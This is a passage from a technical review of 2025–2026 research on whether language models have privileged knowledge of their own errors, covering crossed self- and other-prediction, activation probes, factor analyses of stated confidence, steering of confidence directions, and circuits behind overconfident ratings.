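Totals can also make self-knowledge look greater than it is. If A is simply better at judging questions, it may beat B at predicting A's results, but it will probably beat B at predicting B's results too. A fair comparison needs all four scores, with each model predicting both itself and the other:

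self-advantage = [(A on A) + (B on B) − (A on B) − (B on A)] / 2

Suppose model A scores 80% at predicting its own errors and 78% at predicting model B's, while B scores 74% on its own errors and 72% on A's. A beats B by 8 points on A's errors, but it also beats B by 4 points on B's. The self-advantage is only 2 points, which is how much better each model predicts its own errors than the other's.

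### Two large models predict each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, made this crossed comparison with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, two open-weight models of similar size. Both models wrote paragraph-length answers to MMLU questions, and a judge model with access to the answer key marked them. The researchers then trained each model on either its own answers or the other model's to predict which were right. The prediction was the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether a response was correct. Each predictor was trained on about 10,000 examples and tested on about 3,500 new ones.

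When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen predicted both its own errors and Llama's better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right and Llama gets 78.3%.

To remove that advantage, the researchers hid the answers and had each model predict, from the question alone, whether it or the other model would answer correctly. The two models predicted Qwen's results about equally well, and the same was true for Llama's results, which Llama predicted with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen with 78.2%. If either model had special access to its own state, it should have predicted its own results better than the other model did.

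Those two figures are less informative than they look, because Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "right" would do about as well as either model. But the researchers found a similar pattern without any training and in other model families, so the conclusion doesn't depend on these figures.

They then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the combined records of eight models. It predicted Qwen3-8B's results with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's record. Both predictors are copies of Qwen3-8B, so this doesn't compare a model with an outsider, and the first had about eight times as much training data. But the result does suggest that much of what can be learned about one model's errors can be learned from other models. The predictor trained on eight models also scored 0.876 on Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model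 whose record was not in its training data, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's record.

In another version, the predictor saw only the question and the option that the target model had chosen. When Xiao and colleagues removed the target's name from the prompts, the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.847. The name made little difference, partly because the predictor could often identify the right option itself.

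### Questions that divide the models

All these scores come from full test sets, where agreement between models can hide privileged access, as in the example of A and B. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tried to avoid this problem by looking separately at the questions on which the models disagreed.

They used probes rather than asking the models about themselves. Their three main models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. To predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly, they trained one probe on Llama's own activations at the last token of the question, before it began answering. They trained others on the activations of Qwen and Gemma reading the same question. For comparison, they also used an embedding model of the same kind as Sentence-BERT. They repeated this with each model as the target, on three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA,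 HotpotQA and Mintaka) and two of mathematics (MATH's competition problems and GSM1K's school word problems).

Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. On the full test sets, Llama's and Qwen's activations predicted their own success no better than another model's activations did. Gemma's did slightly better on factual questions, by about 0.02 in AUROC. But Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside predictor of the other two models' success, so its advantage looks more like a generally better representation of questions than self-knowledge.

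The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions where the target and the outside model had opposite results. In a follow-up analysis they added a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, both as a target and as an outsider. The table shows how far each model's own activations beat the best outside model's, in AUROC averaged over layers:

| Target model | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disputed | HotpotQA, disputed | Mintaka, disputed | MATH, disputed |
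|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.025 | +0.023 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | +0.020 | +0.032 | −0.011 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | +0.015 | +0.016 | −0.004 |
| Qwen 3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | +0.015 | 0.000 | −0.009 |

On disputed factual questions, a model's own activations nearly always predict its errors better than an outsider can. With the three smaller models alone, this advantage was statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Adding the larger outsider reduced the number to seven. There was no advantage in mathematics.

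Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%, which is easy to misread. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the model's own activations make up:

share = (own − outside) / (1 − outside)

For Gemma on TriviaQA, a gain of 0.034 is 6.8% of the distance between the outside probe's score and a perfect score, so the outside probe must have scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. By the same arithmetic, the three smaller models' own probes scored between roughly 0.50 and 0.57 on disputed factual questions. Using the best layer instead of the average raises the gains to between 0.03 and 0.08. This is some evidence of privileged information, but not much, and a probe that relied on it would still get many of the disputed questions wrong.

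In the early layers, a model's own activations have no advantage over an outsider's. An advantage appears about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network and grows from there, which fits the idea that the probe detects whether the model has retrieved the fact from memory. In a separate test, the researchers reduced each question to a sentence listing its names and nouns, gave that to the model, and trained new probes on the resulting activations. On the factual sets, these probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' margin over guessing, so much of the signal seems to be familiarity with the people and things in the question. Such familiarity can be private to one model, as with the model that happened to know about the Victorian organist. But this test used only the target model's activations, so it doesn't show whether familiarity accounts for the advantage over outsiders.

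### Whether the choice of questions creates the gap

Testing only on disputed questions, where exactly one of the two models is right, puts the outsider at a disadvantage. Suppose B has an internal signal of whether it knows an answer, and this signal is right about B 70% of the time, on disputed questions as on others. Because the two models usually succeed on the same questions, a probe trained to predict A's results from B's activations will learn to use the signal. But on disputed questions A is right exactly when B is wrong, so the signal is right about A only 30% of the time. Even if A's activations held nothing useful, a probe on them would be right half the time and would beat the outsider by 20 points. That gap would come from B's knowledge of itself, though it would look like evidence that A knows itself.

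Ashuach and colleagues consider a related objection, that disputed questions are unusually hard and hard questions might favour a model's own probe for some unrelated reason. They argue that extra difficulty should weaken all probes equally, whereas the outside probes get much worse and the model's own probes keep an advantage. This reasonably addresses difficulty, but a misleading signal from B would produce the same pattern.

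The null result in mathematics is a better defence. The researchers selected disputed mathematics questions in the same way, so if the selection automatically created a gap, mathematics should show one too. This defence is incomplete because the outsider is misled only if it has a private signal of its own, and perhaps no model has one for mathematics. Even so, the objection casts more doubt on the size of the advantage than on its existence, since B's private signal can mislead a probe about A only if B has such a signal. The results are therefore decent evidence that at least some of these models have private information about factual questions, and weaker evidence about how much each one has. A third model, C, would be a fairer outsider on the questions that divide A and B, because its results aren't bound to be the opposite of A's.

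The mathematical result is also uncertain. GSM1K has only 1,000 problems, and any two models disagreed on just 142 to 216 of them. Outside probes often beat the model's own on this set, by a wide margin in the best layers. MATH is more reliable, with at least 2,500 disputed problems for each pair, and the difference there was close to zero. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends on its structure, which any model can read, whereas success on a factual question depends on what a particular model remembers. Timing may also matter. A model may have begun to retrieve the answer by the time it has read a factual question, but it has done none of the working when it has just read a mathematical problem, and probes of either kind may be unable to predict a slip halfway through.

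### What twenty models say about themselves

Users don't see activations, so it also matters whether models express any private information when asked. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested this in 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Before attempting a question, each model gave a short explanation and a yes or no on whether it could answer correctly. The questions came from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. One was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, which the researchers used without the passages.

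Moran and Whiting first asked whether the models were all judging by the same scale of difficulty. Ordinary correlation is a poor measure of this, because two models can agree completely on which questions are harder and still give different answers if one says yes more readily. Suppose one model says yes to 80 of 100 questions, and another says yes to 40 of those 80 and to no others. The ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.41. They instead used the tetrachoric correlation, which treats each answer as the result of comparing a hidden score with the model's own cut-off, and estimates how closely the hidden scores agree. Here it is 1, because whenever the two models disagree, the same one says yes.

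Moran and Whiting used the tetrachoric correlations between every pair of models to look for factors, meaning underlying scales that would explain the correlations. If every model judged by one shared scale, a single factor would account for most of the variance in confidence. On SQuAD, the largest factor accounted for 55% of the variance and the second for 29%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the figures were 48% and 17%. Moran and Whiting think the second factor is partly an artefact of models that say yes, or no, to nearly everything, because those models' correlations are noisy. The case for one shared scale is weaker in law, where the first two factors were almost equal (36% and 31%). In mathematics and programming, the hidden scores didn't behave as the method assumes, so they treat those results as exploratory.

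The part of models' confidence that a shared scale doesn't explain could still reflect self-knowledge. To test this, the researchers compared models two at a time, checking whether the confident model is more likely to be right when one says it can answer a question and the other says it can't. They call this pairwise calibration and measure it with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when differences in confidence don't predict differences in results. The average over all pairs was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on OmniMath, a set of olympiad problems. Both values are above chance, but tiny.

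A simpler quantity, the covariance, shows what this measure picks up. If c is a model's confidence on a question and p is its result, then

cov(c_A − c_B, p_A − p_B) = cov(c_A, p_A) + cov(c_B, p_B) − cov(c_A, p_B) − cov(c_B, p_A)

Apart from the division by two, tau has the same form as the four-score comparison. It is large if each model's confidence predicts its own results best, and close to zero if A's confidence predicts B's results just as well. To tell which was true, Moran and Whiting shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each confidence judgement attached to its result. This left each model's calibration intact but stopped A's confidence from predicting B's results. Except in MATH, tau was significantly higher in the shuffled data than in the real data. The models' yes and no answers carried information about success, but almost all of it applied to other models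 as well.

Differences in overall ability could explain the small remaining effect. If one model refuses every question and always says it can't answer, the pair scores a point for pairwise calibration whenever the other model says yes and gets the question right, even though the refusing model has shown no insight into any particular question. When the researchers limited the analysis to pairs with similar accuracy, tau fell to about zero on every benchmark except MATH. The MATH result came from pairs in which only one model had been trained in step-by-step reasoning, and that model was often solving the problem when it was supposed to be rating it.

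### The shared scale and the contested questions

Models could still be right to use a shared scale if their success also depends mainly on one. It apparently does on SQuAD, where a single factor accounts for about 68% of the variance in the models' results. Moran and Whiting therefore scored each question on the main confidence factor and the main performance factor, and measured the correlation between the two scores. They then repeated this with only the contested questions, which between 10% and 90% of the models got right and between 10% and 90% expected to get right.

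| Benchmark | Correlation, all questions | Correlation, contested questions |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.591 | 0.230 |
| OmniMath | 0.431 | 0.075 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.376 | 0.189 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.277 | 0.149 |
| MATH | 0.209 | 0.000 |
| LegalBench (contracts) | 0.038 | −0.028 |

On SQuAD, shared confidence explains 35% of the variation in shared performance over all questions, but only 5% over the contested ones. The models' confidence levels are mostly similar on trivial or impossible questions, but predict performance poorly on the rest. Moran and Whiting suggest that confidence on contested questions follows surface cues such as length and vocabulary, but the correlations don't show whether it does.

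Part of the fall is also a matter of arithmetic. Removing the easiest and hardest questions would lower a correlation even if models judged all questions equally well, for the same reason that height predicts success at basketball less well among professionals than among the public. For a straight-line relationship, if the selection shrinks the spread along one axis to a fraction u of what it was, a correlation r becomes

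r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

If dropping the extremes halved the spread, SQuAD's 0.591 would fall to about 0.34 from that alone. The actual figure is lower, at 0.230, but the researchers selected on both axes, which could reduce it further. It is unclear how many questions they dropped, because the paper lists 1,000 SQuAD questions in one place and 1,015 contested ones in another, though the contested questions should be a subset.

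### Other models as judges

Because a single yes or no is a noisy measurement, Moran and Whiting's final comparison used repeated answers. For each benchmark they picked one model with typical accuracy and confidence, or two for SQuAD, and asked the same question about its chances of being right 20 times at a high sampling temperature. They took the share of yes answers as the model's own judgement and compared it with the consensus, which was the share of all the models that had said yes when asked once about themselves. They also trained a simple classifier on features of the question and of the reasoning that the model wrote before its yes or no, such as its length and the number of words like "maybe" and "wait". The table gives the AUROC of each for predicting whether that model would be right.

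| Benchmark | Model | Its own judgement | Consensus of all models | Classifier on question and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |
| OmniMath | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
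| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |

The consensus beat the model's own judgement in six of the seven rows and nearly tied with it in the other. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, asking a panel of models whether they could answer a question predicted Haiku's errors much better than asking Haiku about itself.

This finding is useful in practice, but it doesn't rule out that the model has private information about itself. An average over many judges is usually better than any one of them because their errors partly cancel out. The consensus also appears to include the model's own judgement, but only as one of about twenty votes. A sharper test would add the model's own judgement to the consensus and check whether the prediction improves. If it did, the model would have information about itself that the others lacked, even if the consensus was better overall.

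The classifier beat the model's own judgement in four rows, although unlike the model it had been trained on which answers were right. Its strongest clue was the length of the reasoning. The more a model wrote about whether it could answer, the more likely it was to be wrong. So a model's text can contain evidence about its chances of being right that its yes-or-no judgement doesn't reflect. Anyone who reads the text has the same evidence, so it isn't privileged.

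### Information in the activations and in the answer

The two newer studies measured different things, which could explain why their results seem to disagree. Ashuach and colleagues examined models' activations and found privileged information about facts, while Moran and Whiting examined models' answers and found none in any subject. The activations could easily contain privileged information that doesn't appear in the answers.

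Yes-or-no answers also hide differences in confidence. If one model is 95% sure and another is 60% sure, both may say yes. At temperature zero, where a model always gives its most likely reply, a slight preference for yes looks the same as an overwhelming one. Moran and Whiting chose this format because models from different companies use percentage scales differently, and because many companies don't reveal their models' probabilities. Those are good reasons, but the format makes a small private signal hard to detect. The advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found was only 0.015 to 0.034 in most cases, on about a fifth of the questions. An effect that small could easily go unnoticed in yes-or-no answers even if models did express it.

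The SQuAD results may also exaggerate how much the models share. The people who wrote its questions had a passage in front of them, so some questions make little sense without it. If a question is about who won "the game" without specifying which game, the problem is obvious, and every model should respond that it can't answer. That would strengthen the shared factor without revealing anything about how models judge questions they might be able to answer. Moran and Whiting acknowledge that removing the passages probably made some questions ambiguous.

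Xiao and colleagues' experiment falls between the other two because they trained models to express any information they had about themselves in their answers. Even after this training, neither large model had an advantage in predicting its own errors. But they compared accuracy over the full test set, where a small advantage on disputed questions would barely change the result. Repeating their test on the factual questions where Qwen and Llama disagree would show whether training can bring the private part of the signal into a model's answers.

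On current evidence, an outsider predicts a model's errors about as well as the model itself does, in good part because the question alone helps predict them. In the work on the Approximate Question-side Effect, a tiny network that read only the question did nearly as well as Llama's own activations on familiar kinds of question. Any further information a model has about its own errors seems to be slight, to concern facts more than mathematics, and to be hard to find in what it says.

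### Predicting behaviour in general

Researchers have also tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider can, in cases where there may be no right or wrong answer. A model with good access to its own workings should have an advantage here too, but the evidence about errors is indirect, because a model could know how it tends to behave without knowing when it is wrong.

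Most results show that a model has no advantage over an outsider in predicting its own errors. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, trained models to predict whether a change to the prompt would change their behaviour. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short computer program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two of its variables. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on such cases, using each model's own behaviour in one version and the other model's in another. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other could predict its own. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also reports no consistent advantage for a model predicting or explaining its own behaviour. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did show an advantage on a single task, but on others the stronger model was sometimes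 better at judging both models' behaviour.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a record of their own past behaviour and asked them to predict how often they would behave in certain ways. Their predictions correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.19 on average. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached 0.28. The models also did no better with their own record than with another model's.

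The best evidence on the other side comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had models make a decision, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain it. A second model then predicted what the first would decide in a slightly different case, using either the first model's explanation or one by a model from another family that had made the same decision. The models' own explanations removed 30% to 36% of the prediction errors, depending on the family, while the substitutes removed 28% to 33%. Like the gap on disputed factual questions, this advantage was small but consistent, ranging from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points and statistically reliable in all five families. Some of it may come from models having seen their own reasoning before they wrote the explanation, but Gemma 3, the one family that doesn't reason first, still had an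 advantage of 1.7 points.

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) reports a related test of five newer frontier models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The models proposed ideas for improving machine-learning systems and predicted how much each idea would help. They were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' (the difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.08). This rules out a sizeable bias in their own favour, but a model without that bias could still be better or worse than an outsider at telling which of its own ideas will fail.

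## Whether the stated number follows the internal signal

A model may have information about its own errors that doesn't show in its stated confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli compared several measures of Gemma 3 4B's confidence on the same 1,000 trivia questions. The small Google model answered 57% of them correctly. The measures included probes trained on 2,000 other questions.

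| Measure of confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.554 |
| Entropy of the probabilities for the first token | 0.701 |
| Probe at the end of the answer, last layer | 0.805 |
| Probe at the end of the answer, middle layer | 0.837 |

Gemma stated close to maximum confidence on 97.7% of the questions.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports a similar gap in calibration. An 8-billion-parameter forecasting model was right 70% of the time when its stated confidence was 93%, and 44% of the time when its stated confidence was 75%. The calibration error of its stated confidence was 0.093, compared with 0.044 for a probe of its activations.

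A calibration gap is weak evidence that the activations contain information the model doesn't report. The probe is trained on answers that researchers have marked right or wrong, so it learns how often such answers are right. Anyone with the same marks could correct the stated figures without looking inside the model, by reading every 93% as 70% and every 75% as 44%. That would improve calibration but keep the answers ranked in the same order, so the AUROC wouldn't change. The AUROC gap in Gemma is therefore better evidence of unreported information.

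### Two directions nearly at right angles

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar explain the gap by the geometry of the models' activations. They mainly studied versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B trained only to predict text, and looked for two directions in each model's activations.

To find the direction for accuracy, the researchers used a prompt that asked only for an answer. They sampled 50 answers to each question and trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt to predict the share of correct answers. In Qwen, the probe explained up to 55% of the variation in this share on new questions. To find the direction for stated confidence, they used a prompt that asked the model to rate its chance of solving the problem from 0 to 100 without solving it. A probe for this rating explained up to 85% of its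 variation.

The weights of the accuracy probe and the confidence probe each define a direction, and the cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.04 at every layer, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so these two are almost as unrelated as random ones. Moving the activations along the accuracy direction would barely change the confidence probe's output.

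The two readings could still be correlated, just as height and weight are even though a chart plots them at right angles. Miao and Ungar therefore compared groups of directions for each quantity, and the best-matching combinations mostly had correlations of 0.23 to 0.36. The confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power after they removed ten accuracy directions from the activations, and the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% after they removed ten confidence directions. They also used a simpler method, which finds each direction by subtracting the average activations for low values from those for high values, and the cosine between the two directions was then up to 0.26. Stated confidence and accuracy are thus weakly related in these models, though the strength of the relation depends on the method.

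The accuracy direction comes from activations at the end of the question, before the model has answered, so it may represent how hard the question is. The paper does not compare it with a classifier that sees only the text. The earlier results on difficulty showed that the words of a maths problem are a good guide to whether a model will solve it.

### Steering the rating to match the probe

To steer the model, Miao and Ungar built a confidence direction from eleven versions of the rating prompt. One told the model that it was extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities, others encouraged it to be honest or to trust its reasoning, and one gave no advice. For each question, they subtracted the average activations for ratings below 25 from the average for ratings above 75, and averaged the results over all questions. Each comparison uses a single question, so the direction can't simply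 represent topic or difficulty, but it could represent compliance with an instruction to sound cautious or confident.

Steering the models along this direction changed their confidence ratings substantially. Llama's average stated confidence on competition maths problems was 45% without steering, 18% when steered down and 86% when steered up. A direction built from maths problems also changed ratings on trivia and general knowledge, though Qwen's average moved by only about 11 points across the full steering range.

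The researchers then combined the two directions. For each maths problem, the accuracy probe predicted the model's chance of success, and a program chose the steering strength that usually produced a rating at that level. The final figure was the average of 50 steered ratings.

| Model | Calibration error before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 points | 3.7 points |
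| Mistral 7B | 35.1 points | 3.3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.0 points | 10.7 points |

The paper describes this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, but its own figures range from 3.4 to 10.6. The improvement is large either way, but an outside program, not the model, reads the accuracy signal. The program then steers the model to state the matching number, and it could just as well print that number itself. The result shows that the activations contain useful information and that steering can control the rating, but not that the model could have based its rating on that information without help.

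Miao and Ungar tested this system only on maths and don't report a comparison with random directions. That comparison matters because better calibration after an intervention isn't enough to establish what a direction represents. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026), steering Llama 3.3 70B along 20 random directions had little effect on its calibration. Training with random directions did improve calibration, but less than training with a direction for ambiguity.

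### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues searched for the parts of the network that raise stated confidence. They studied assistant versions of Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, and ran a shorter check on Qwen 2.5 7B. The questions came from PopQA (factual questions about subjects of varying fame), MMLU, and NQOpen (questions people typed into Google).

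The model answered a question and then, in a second step, rated its answer from 0 to 99. Whenever the answer was wrong, the researchers repeated the second step with the true answer in its place and every other word unchanged, so any difference in the rating must come from the answer. To detect small differences, they subtracted the network's average raw score for six low ratings (0 to 30) from its average for six high ratings (70 to 99). Changes in this gap correlated with changes in the actual rating at 0.82 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama.

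The true answer sometimes increased the lean, sometimes made little difference, and sometimes reduced it sharply. Where the lean fell sharply, the model was more confident in its own mistake than in the truth, and Zhao and colleagues used only these cases to find the components responsible. In Qwen, nearly all of the top ten were feed-forward blocks (which process each token separately) in the last third of the network. In Llama, four feed-forward blocks and two attention heads, from the middle of the network onwards, mattered most. Eight of Qwen's top ten and seven of Llama's were the same for all three sets of questions. Cutting the 3,000 highest-ranked connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the lean on PopQA and NQOpen.

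The researchers then steered the top ten components and measured calibration error on every question, including those the model had answered correctly. The table gives the result at the best steering strength for each model and dataset.

| Model | PopQA | MMLU | NQOpen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.492 → 0.111 | 0.281 → 0.188 | 0.551 → 0.103 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.570 → 0.020 | 0.171 → 0.074 | 0.507 → 0.088 |
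| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.647 → 0.068 | – | 0.626 → 0.109 |

These components clearly help produce high ratings. Whether the steered ratings better distinguish right answers from wrong ones is less clear, because lowering every rating also improves the calibration of an overconfident model. A model that is right on 20% of questions and always states 20%, like Cacioli's Model A, has a calibration error of 0. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is 0.16.

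Llama's results on PopQA suggest that something like this happened under the harshest intervention, which replaced the components' outputs with a fixed average. It cut the calibration error to 0.018, but the Brier score was 0.161. Moderate steering had a larger calibration error of 0.063 and a better Brier score of 0.146, so the ratings probably retained more information about individual answers. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to accuracy without changing the model, reduced the calibration error on the same task to 0.008. Zhao and colleagues present their method as a way to understand overconfidence and don't claim that it works better than such corrections.

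Another test on Qwen 2.5 3B shows what the components respond to. For example, when the model said that Henry Feilden was an architect, the researchers tried four replacements. The figures are averages over many questions.

| Type of replacement | Example | Change in the lean towards high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | Politician | −8.50 |
| True answer in other words | Political leader | −8.24 |
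| Plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | Board game | −8.68 |

A plausible wrong answer lowered the lean almost as much as the correct answer did, and it led to the same top ten components. These components therefore don't detect whether an answer is correct, but they may detect whether it is the model's own most likely answer, which would make them closer to a measure of output consistency. Stated confidence here depended strongly on the answer, though not on whether it was correct, which qualifies the claim in *ADVICE* that confidence hardly depends on the answer.

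The search covered only cases where the truth reduced the lean. Zhao and colleagues repeated it on cases where the truth increased the lean, and the two top-ten lists had no components in common. Other parts of the model may therefore sometimes raise its confidence in a true answer.

### Errors that look like recall

Reporting the internal signal more accurately can help only if the model's activations distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, and that recall can also produce wrong answers.

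Suppose a model has to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of". The correct answer is Honolulu, but the model may say Chicago because Obama and Chicago often appear together in its training text. Cheang and colleagues call this an associated hallucination. If the prompt instead names an obscure person, such as Brenda Johnston, the model may have nothing to recall and produce a common city such as Portland. They call this an unassociated hallucination.

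They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual prompts of this kind. To classify each error, they blocked attention to the person or thing in the question and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They counted the error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Associated errors were 16% of all its errors, but about 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects.

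The researchers then tested how well various signals separate Llama's correct answers from each type of error:

| Signal | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the last token's activations | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe of the subject's activations | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe of attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

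Part of this pattern follows from the definition, because the researchers sorted errors by how much they depended on the subject. Associated errors therefore have to resemble correct recall in that respect. But altering the subject's own activations, which were not used in the sorting, also affected correct answers and associated errors in similar ways.

Training the model to decline gave a similar result. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions that had led to associated errors.

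These results suggest a limit on how informative stated confidence could be. If a share w of the errors are associated, the overall AUROC is a weighted average of the figures for the two types:

AUROC = w × AUROC(associated) + (1 − w) × AUROC(unassociated)

If a model could state exactly what the best probe finds, its overall AUROC would be about 0.89 (0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93, using Llama's 16% share of associated errors). On the most popular subjects, it would be about 0.86. Despite these high figures, the model would still often be confident when it made an associated error.

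This limit applies to one kind of signal, the model's state before it answers. Reading "Chicago" afterwards might activate knowledge in the model that conflicts with that answer, as the second-order account proposes. Cho and colleagues found some support for this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In four models, probes at the end of an answer had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94, compared with 0.44 to 0.64 for measures based on the models' outputs. However, people had written the answers, and the probes transferred poorly to other datasets, so the probes may have learned what popular misconceptions sound like. On three other, more ordinary question sets, the probability that Qwen2 7B assigned to "true" worked about as well as the internal measure.

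### Three explanations of the gap

A model might have a usable signal of correctness that its rating doesn't reflect, perhaps because it is strongly inclined to give high numbers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes a clear case with yes-or-no answers. Qwen3 0.6B had to judge whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and it said yes every time, although half did not. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but the difference between the raw scores for "yes" and "no" also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.89. The score for "yes" was always higher, and subtracting a constant from the difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8B version, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the raw scores. Researchers could check stated confidence in the same way, by using the probabilities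 of all possible ratings instead of only the rating the model gives.

The rating might instead follow a different signal, such as one from the components that respond to a model's favoured answer. The "commit-readiness" that Kumaran found in stated confidence could be closely related to that signal. The rating might also follow how plausible the output looks. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes detected when a model was working from a corrupted intermediate step, but its stated confidence depended mainly on whether the final output looked plausible.

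A trained probe may also extract information the model can't use. The probe is trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong and can combine weak clues from across a layer, whereas the model may have no later step that combines them. Some of those clues may also be available to anyone who reads the answer. Villuri and colleagues report that ten simple features of an answer's text matched or beat probes at predicting whether freely written answers to new kinds of question were right.

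Steering could separate these explanations. A researcher would find the direction for correctness, steer the model along it, and measure both the confidence rating and some other behaviour that should depend on correctness. They would then check whether the effects are larger than those from steering along random directions of the same size.

| Explanation | Effect on the rating | Effect on other behaviour, such as choosing an answer |
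|---|---|---|
| The rating ignores a usable signal | The probabilities of the possible ratings shift, even if the stated number stays the same | Yes |
| The rating follows a different signal | None, but steering the other signal changes it | Yes |
| The probe finds information the model can't use | None | None |

Parts of this experiment have been done. When Cho and colleagues steered Qwen2 7B along its correctness direction, the share of false answers changed by 9.1 percentage points between the two extremes, compared with 0.8 for random directions, so the model uses at least some of what the probe finds. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) reports a test on LLaDA 8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in text over several passes rather than left to right. Steering along a correctness direction changed how strongly the model endorsed its own answer but not how often it was right. This comes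 closest to the test in the table, but it measured endorsement rather than a stated number. Zhao and colleagues showed that steering a different signal changes the rating, but they didn't also steer a correctness direction.

Fine-tuning provides less direct evidence. It raised the AUROC of Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.774. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) attributes a similar improvement in Llama 3 8B to a closer link between late activations and stated confidence. Stated confidence can therefore convey much more than it does by default, although training may have created the link.

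### A signal can cause the rating and still be a poor guide

None of this contradicts the evidence that Gemma 3 27B stores a signal just after its answer and uses it to rate its confidence. The model could use that signal even if the signal didn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Its stored signal is high for 54 of the right answers and 28 of the 40 wrong ones, and the model states 90% confidence when the signal is high and 50% when it is low. Switching the signal between high and low would always change the stated confidence, yet the AUROC of that confidence would be only 0.60. A signal that shows whether the model has recalled something could behave like this, because it would be high both for correct answers and for errors like saying Obama was born in Chicago.

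Kumaran and colleagues could predict whether Gemma's answers were correct even from tokens where steering didn't change the rating, so the rating may not use all of that information. The stored signal may also differ from the confidence direction that Miao and Ungar found, because their models rated a problem without answering it.

The size of the gap probably also depends on the model. On trivia, Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence was nearly as informative as the average log probability of its answers. The 4B version's stated confidence was close to chance, though it was tested with a different prompt. Most of the evidence that stated confidence doesn't reflect internal information about correctness comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

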